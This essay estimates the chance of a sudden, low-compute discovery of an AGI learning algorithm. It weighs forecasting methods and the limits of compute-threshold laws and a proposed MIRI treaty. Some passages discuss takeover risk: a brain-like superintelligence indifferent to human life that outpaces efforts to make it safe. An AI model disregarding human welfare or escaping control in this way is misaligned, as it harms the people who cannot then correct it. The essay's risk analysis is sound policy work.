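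This is the clearest case so far of a machine discovering a better general learning method than people had. However, the rule consists of a network's weights, so it is neither short nor easy to understand. The search also relied on a framework that people had designed, including deep networks, rewards and gradient descent.

AlphaEvolve, which DeepMind announced in May 2025, uses LLMs to propose edits to a program. An automatic test scores each result, and the system keeps the best versions and repeats the process. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the best method derived from Volker Strassen's 1969 algorithm. It also sped up part of the software that trains Google's models, which cut their training time by about 1%. In early 2026, DeepMind researchers applied AlphaEvolve to learning algorithms for games with several players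 and hidden information, such as poker. The evolved algorithms beat the best hand-designed ones in most of the games tested, and they used mechanisms that a person would be unlikely to think of.

These systems improved one component at a time, and none found a new paradigm. Each also had a fast automatic score, which a search for general intelligence would lack.

### Whether an LLM could find the next paradigm

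In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes disagrees with people who expect LLMs to make the discovery. He thinks LLMs will probably help, but only in the way that earlier research tools have, such as Google and PyTorch, a software library for building neural networks. He also isn't sure he would care if he turned out to be wrong, because the dangers that concern him come after the new paradigm exists, whether people or LLMs discover it.

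In 2026, Claude found short solutions to the Jacobian and invariant subspace problems. Comparing it with earlier tools such as PyTorch, which never proposed ideas, therefore seems to understate what it can do.

However, AI's poor results in open-ended research that year support him, because finding a new paradigm requires the same judgement about which unproven ideas deserve more work.

Byrnes's expectation that the algorithm needs little compute makes his doubts harder to defend. If ten chips and two weeks are enough for a convincing test, a company with 100,000 chips could run about 260,000 tests a year, and LLMs could write the code for all of them. That is a large number of tests for a search that starts from sensible guesses, and the roughly 100,000 papers on the brain that Byrnes mentions contain many such guesses. A blind search would need far more, because 260,000 tests would cover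 only the programs about 18 bits long. If each test instead needs a large data centre for months, AI will speed up the search much less, because it can propose ideas much faster than anyone can test them.

Doubling the speed of research changes the forecast less than how fundamental the missing idea is, which is the input forecasters know least about. Suppose the idea is about as big as the Transformer, and that a new paradigm of that size has a 50% chance of being the right one. The Lindy rule gives a 53% chance of such a paradigm in the next ten years, so the chance of finding the right one is about 26%. If AI doubles the speed of the search, ten years of research achieve what would otherwise take 20, and the chance rises to 34%. For an idea as basic as neural networks, the chance is 6% without AI's help and 11% with it.

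## Weighing a possibility that cannot be excluded

Saying that nobody can exclude a sudden discovery means only that its probability is above zero. That probability could be one in three or one in a billion. Anyone deciding how much to spend preparing for such a discovery needs to know which figure is closer, and over what period.

A lack of visible signs doesn't make the probability of a sudden discovery close to zero. How far it lowers the probability depends on how likely a sign would be if the discovery were near. Suppose a person thinks there is a 10% chance that some group is about to find a core algorithm, and a 30% chance that such a group would already have attracted attention. If there is no news of one, the 10% falls only to 0.07/(0.07 + 0.90), or about 7%.

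People on both sides confuse possibility with probability. A reader commenting on Astral Codex Ten complained that people who worry about AGI defend the modest claim that it is unlikely but worth acting on, then behave as though it were almost certain, for instance by bringing up superintelligence in every discussion of future politics. Another reader replied that these are often different people, and that someone who believes the chance is 90% can fairly argue for "at least 10%" if 10% is enough to justify the policy. The same reader described the opposite mistake, in which a sceptic shows that the chance is no higher than 82% and concludes that nothing needs to be done. The people Scott Alexander argues against in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* make a similar mistake when they treat the need for a new paradigm as a reason not to worry.

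### The four claims over ten years

The table gives two illustrative sets of probabilities for the four claims behind a sudden discovery of AGI in the next ten years, and the product of each set. A large jump here means an advance equal to at least two years of recent AI progress, made all at once.

| Claim, given the ones above it | Cautious case | Favourable case | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A simple core algorithm exists | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
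| It is not already in use | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| Someone finds it within ten years | 0.25 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| Finding it causes a large jump | 0.3 | 0.7 | 2.3 |
| All four | 2% | 18% | 9.6 |

The jump contributes most to the gap. Raising only that number in the cautious case, from 0.3 to 0.7, increases the result from 1.9% to 4.4%, while raising any one of the other numbers to its favourable value increases it to 3%. Disagreement about timing matters less. Two people who agree exactly on how fast researchers find new ideas can still differ sixfold because they disagree about whether LLMs lack a compact core and how much such a core would add.

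Ryan Greenblatt estimated about a 10% chance of a jump this large before AI can fully automate AI research. This figure lies between the two results, but it is only a rough check because it has no fixed date and includes algorithmic advances that are not simple.

The remaining 82% or 98% includes the possibility that AGI arrives by another route or without a jump.

### Whether multiplying makes the answer too low

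Yudkowsky thinks this way of estimating is unreliable, and calls the error the multiple-stage fallacy. *Multiple stage fallacy*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital, illustrates it with a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015, Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination, and gave him at best a 50% chance at each, or about 2% overall. By late March 2016, Trump had passed four of them. Silver's figures then implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets put the chance at 75%.

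The low forecast may have been reasonable in August. The mistake was to assume that a candidate who had already won four times would still have only an even chance in each remaining stage. Arbital gives several other reasons why multiplying the probabilities of stages produces too low an estimate. People avoid probabilities near 0 or 1, so a long enough list of stages makes anything look unlikely. Some stages turn out to be unnecessary. A sceptic who wants a low answer will also be tempted to list more stages.

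*generalization and the multiple stage fallacy*, a dialogue on LessWrong, shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose a claim has a 90% chance of being true, and someone divides it into 24 steps. If they give each step a seemingly generous 95%, the total comes to only 29%. To reach 90%, they would have to give each step about 99.6%, which most people would hesitate to assign.

An answer on the same page defends multiplying the probabilities, since the rule for combining conditional probabilities is a theorem. On this view, the mistakes are treating optional steps as necessary and failing to properly imagine a world where the earlier steps have happened.

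*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) multiplies the probabilities of ten steps and estimates a 0.4% chance that, by 2043, AI will be able to do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. It gives a 60% chance to the invention of suitable algorithms, 16% to running costs below $25 an hour, and 46% to building enough chips and power stations. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admit that a product of ten probabilities is almost bound to be low, but say that they used conditional probabilities and did not overlook other routes.

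Several of their steps depend on how much computing power the algorithm needs, though, so this one fact can change them all at once. If one consumer graphics chip is enough, as Byrnes expects, then running costs and chip production are no longer obstacles. Setting the probabilities for both steps to 1 raises their answer from 0.4% to 5.4%. Their figures could still be right, because they already gave some weight to algorithms that need little computing power.

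The four-claim product has the same weakness. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that Byrnes's general picture of intelligence is right, and fills in the claims separately for each possibility:

| Claim | Byrnes broadly right (20%) | Byrnes broadly wrong (80%) | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A simple core algorithm exists | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| It is not already in use | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
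| Someone finds it within ten years | 0.45 | 0.2 | 0.25 |
| Finding it causes a large jump | 0.9 | 0.15 | 0.3 |
| All four | 33% | 0.5% | 7% |

The averages in the last column are the numbers in the cautious case, and multiplying them gives 2%. The correct answer is 0.2 × 33% + 0.8 × 0.5%, or about 7%. The product is too low because finding a simple algorithm within ten years that LLMs lack would raise the chance that Byrnes is right from 20% to 74%, and the probability of a large jump would then be 0.7, not 0.3. Anyone who filled in the cautious case by asking how plausible each claim looks today has therefore underestimated the result by more than a factor of three.

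A forecaster can also make an event look too likely by listing many alternative routes to it, as *disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* points out. If a forecaster gives each of ten independent routes a 5% chance, which hardly sounds like an exaggeration, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 40%. If the true figure for each is 1%, the total is only about 10%.

Yudkowsky advises against multiplying the probabilities of separate stages at all. That avoids the bias, but it also hides where people disagree. A forecaster can instead estimate the probability of the whole event directly, then multiply the stage probabilities and look for the reason if the two answers differ. This keeps most of the benefit of breaking the event into stages, with less risk of the bias.

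### How evidence should change the estimate

Bayes' rule describes how to revise a probability when new evidence arrives. Let *H* be the hypothesis that someone will find a core algorithm, one not already in use, within ten years. The cautious numbers give *H* about 6% and the favourable ones 26%, so take a prior of 10%. Now suppose that during the next year a small model beats much larger ones on a broad range of tasks and keeps its lead when other groups scale it up. Call this evidence *E*. It might have a 20% chance of appearing in a given year if *H* is true, but only 2% if *H* is false, because most surprising results fail when somebody enlarges them. Then

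P(*H* given *E*) = (0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.02 × 0.9) = 0.53

A single result of this kind would raise the estimate from 10% to 53%. If the year instead brings steady LLM progress and no such model, the same assumptions give

P(*H* given no *E*) = (0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.98 × 0.9) = 0.083

The estimate falls only from 10% to about 8%, because a quiet year was likely either way. Five quiet years in a row would lower it to 4%, or slightly less, because part of the ten years would be over. The estimate should therefore usually fall slowly and occasionally rise sharply. It is a mistake to never lower it in quiet years, or to treat a few quiet years as a refutation.

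The test has to be broad, and the lead has to hold at larger scale. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model met neither condition. If its score on one kind of puzzle was twice as likely if *H* is true as if it is false, the estimated probability of *H* should have risen from 10% to 18%, then fallen back nearly to 10% after ARC Prize's analysis.

Steady LLM progress is stronger evidence against a missing core if it comes in areas where people like Byrnes do not expect it. Even higher scores in mathematics would change little, since both sides now expect them. LLMs choosing good research projects or running companies without help would count heavily against the claim that they lack something essential. Because better LLMs also leave less room for a jump, someone might lower the last number in the favourable case from 0.7 to 0.5, which would reduce the total from 18% to 13%.

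### Acting on a small probability

A small chance of a very large effect deserves resources if they reduce the expected loss by more than they cost. In symbols, a measure is worth taking if

*p* × *h* × *r* × *L* > *C*

where *p* is the chance of a sudden discovery, *h* is the chance that it leads to disaster if nobody has prepared, *r* is the fraction of that danger the measure removes, *L* is the size of the loss and *C* is the cost of the measure. Take the cautious 2% for *p*, 10% for *h*, 1% for *r*, and a loss of $100 trillion, which is somewhat less than the world produces in a year. The measure is then worth up to $2 billion. With the favourable 18% it is worth up to $18 billion.

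People who agree about *p* may disagree sharply about *h*. Byrnes expects a brain-like superintelligence to be indifferent to human life unless someone makes a conceptual breakthrough in controlling it, which puts *h* close to 1. Someone who thinks a new learning method would be about as easy to control as an LLM would choose a much smaller *h* and might reasonably spend much less.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that a 10% chance of human extinction from AI is unacceptable. It points out that governments strictly regulate nuclear power and other industries to prevent accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people. The 10% covers every way AI might cause extinction, so it can't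 be used as the probability of a sudden discovery. But the comparison shows that a risk of a few per cent is well within the range that governments normally act on.

Critics sometimes call such reasoning Pascal's mugging, after a thought experiment that Yudkowsky published in 2007. A stranger threatens to use magical powers to kill an unimaginably large number of people unless his victim gives him five dollars. The threat is almost certainly empty, but if its probability is above zero, the stranger can name a number of deaths so large that multiplying the two seems to show that the victim should pay.

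Preparing for a sudden discovery differs from this because the probability is perhaps 2% to 18%, not one in a trillion. People routinely insure their houses against fires that have less than a 1% chance of happening in any year. Evidence from brains, past technologies and experiments can also raise or lower the estimate, whereas the stranger's threat rests only on his word. The calculation above uses a loss of ordinary size and doesn't depend on trillions of future lives. Someone who could defend only a one-in-a-billion chance, and relied on enormous stakes to justify preparing, would be making an argument much closer to the mugger's.

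Each side also tries to place the burden of proof on the other. One reader of Astral Codex Ten thought sceptics have to explain why AI progress should stop short of AGI. AI Impacts puts the burden on those who expect a sudden jump. These positions are compatible, since AI can keep improving without a jump.

The evidence required for a decision should depend on the proposed action. A small grant to study how brain-like AI might be controlled needs only a plausible argument, because little is lost if the argument is wrong, but a law that forbids people to publish their research needs much stronger evidence.

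No one knows enough to rule out AGI arriving in 2030 or as late as 2060. *Foom & Doom 1* makes this point to readers who expect AGI within five years, and Byrnes accepts that it could take more than 25. He thinks that 5 and 25 years call for much the same urgency, because people already plan decades ahead for pensions, infrastructure and the climate. That is right for research that takes a long time to mature, but other decisions depend on the date. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders mention people so convinced of imminent AGI that they neglect to save or have children. Even in the favourable case, there is an 82% chance that no such discovery transforms the next ten years, so it is unwise to adopt a plan that only makes sense if one does.

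### Rules that count computing power

Most laws on the risks of the most advanced AI use training compute to decide which models they cover. Under *Article 51* of the European Union's AI Act, in the European Commission's text of July 2026, officials presume that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. Such models count as posing systemic risk, and their providers have extra duties. In the Illinois legislature's text, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU threshold. Only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have the heaviest duties, such as a yearly independent audit. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the law closely follows the definitions and thresholds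 California and New York had already adopted.

These thresholds have a good purpose. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024) explains that regulators can estimate compute before training begins and check it afterwards, and that the thresholds spare small companies, universities and individual researchers. *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, published by the AI news site Transformer, adds that testing every model for dangerous abilities would require thousands of expensive evaluations and ruin many start-ups.

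But Byrnes expects the discovery to come from the people the thresholds exempt. The table compares the training run he has in mind, roughly 5 × 10²¹ operations on ten chips, with the thresholds in the laws and with the MIRI treaty's much stricter limits, as given in MIRI's *Summary* (2026).

| Rule | Limit in operations | Multiple of Byrnes's training run |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois, definition of a frontier model | 10²⁶ | 20,000 |
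| EU, presumption of high-impact capabilities | 10²⁵ | 2,000 |
| MIRI treaty, ban on all training | 10²⁴ | 200 |
| MIRI treaty, ban on further training of existing models | 10²³ | 20 |
| MIRI treaty, monitoring | 10²² | 2 |

The treaty would also forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored buildings, but the ten chips used in this run fall below that limit too. Export controls would also fail, because nobody can keep so few chips away from determined buyers.

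The rules look better if the first working version is a thousand times less efficient. Its training compute would then be five times the treaty's limit for all training, but still half the threshold for the EU's presumption and a twentieth of the one in Illinois's definition. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends using compute only as an initial filter, and expects its link with risk to weaken gradually as algorithms improve. A gradual change would give lawmakers time to lower the thresholds, but a sudden discovery would not.

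The problem also does not depend on a core algorithm. Puri (2026) argues in *Small models, big threats* that models that need little compute are already becoming more capable and more dangerous, partly because developers have learned to compress larger models.

The EU has a partial remedy, because the Commission can classify a model by its abilities, whatever its training compute. Article 52 lets it do so on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. The Commission must also update the thresholds when better algorithms make them obsolete. The power to classify by ability would cover a powerful model trained with little compute that somebody had released and others had tested. It would be little help in Byrnes's scenario, where the developers are probably still experimenting when the system becomes superintelligent and officials have no reason to look at it. The Illinois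 bill encourages but does not require developers to report serious incidents with smaller models.

### Safety research, secrecy and limits on research

Because rules based on compute would probably miss a method that needs little compute, Byrnes recommends doing the safety research before the method looks important. Researchers can already study how the brain produces motives such as curiosity and kindness, and work out how to test an unfamiliar AI system in isolation. He doesn't think they can leave this work to the new AI, because by the time it could help, turning it into a superintelligence would be much easier than making it safe.

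This research is cheap and would still be useful if the discovery came late. Its main weakness is that nobody knows what the algorithm will look like, so much of the work may apply to the wrong kind of system. It could also make the discovery happen sooner, because understanding how the brain's motives guide learning is part of understanding how the brain learns.

That risk is one argument for publication norms under which researchers would withhold results that seem likely to lead to a core algorithm. Such norms need no new law, but they would work only if nearly everyone followed them. Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to catch; outsiders could correct the popular explanation of the Hierarchical Reasoning Model because they had its code. If the discovery itself stays secret, Byrnes notes, the public can't assess the danger and most safety researchers can't work on it. If it gets out, many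 groups will race to use it. The best outcome he can imagine is that one careful group keeps the algorithm secret and uses a long lead for testing. He thinks this would gain months at most.

Scher and colleagues want to go further and restrict the research itself. They admit that this is normally a bad idea, but argue that limits on computing power can't last without it. They assume that efficiency triples each year. At that rate, in a little over four years a developer could achieve with 10²² operations what now takes 10²⁴, and eventually home computers would be powerful enough to be dangerous. They also concede that a method outside deep learning would probably need far less computing power, and that their agreement "would not be robust" to such a method succeeding.

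In the version of the treaty on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Article VIII covers research on improving the methods behind frontier models, on training methods designed for consumer hardware, and on AI paradigms "beyond machine learning". An international body would decide which of this research to monitor and which to ban, and nobody could fund, teach or publish banned research. Under Article IX, each country would set up an agency to keep in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields and punish violations. Scher and colleagues think enforcement is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. They think governments could rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence.

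That estimate is more convincing for frontier LLMs than for a core algorithm, because a student with a few chips might find a new learning rule without belonging to any group that an agency would think to watch. The clause on paradigms beyond machine learning also might not cover Byrnes's algorithm, which would be a form of machine learning. A broader definition might include ordinary neuroscience, since a laboratory that studies how the cortex learns, perhaps to treat strokes, is working on the same problem.

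Byrnes would like AGI to arrive as late as possible, but he thinks regulation of people who play with small models and post the results online is too unlikely to be worth discussing. He recalls that the United States once restricted the export of an encryption algorithm, which spread anyway, and that the restrictions were found unconstitutional. A federal appeals court did rule that way in 1999, though it later withdrew the opinion. Nuclear weapons are a more encouraging precedent for the treaty, because American law has kept some physics secret since 1946. But a bomb also requires rare materials and large factories, so a leaked idea is not enough to build one, whereas a leaked learning algorithm would be enough to build AGI if Byrnes is right about the compute required.

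He also worries that campaigns against LLMs may backfire. Researchers who want to replace LLMs with something more powerful can tell campaigners that they dislike LLMs too, and often describe their own work as more controllable or robust. Limiting only large training runs could also backfire by giving talented people a reason to look for methods that need less computing power.

The drawbacks of these measures differ far more than the two probability estimates do. A 2% chance easily justifies early safety research and small steps that Byrnes favours, such as assuring companies that they can cooperate on safety without breaking competition law. Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty would mean giving up useful AI, burdening industry and creating powers that a government could abuse. Even an 18% chance of a cheap and sudden discovery would be a weak reason to accept those drawbacks, because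 the treaty is least able to prevent cheap discoveries. The main reason for the treaty has to be the danger from large-scale AI, which it could stop.
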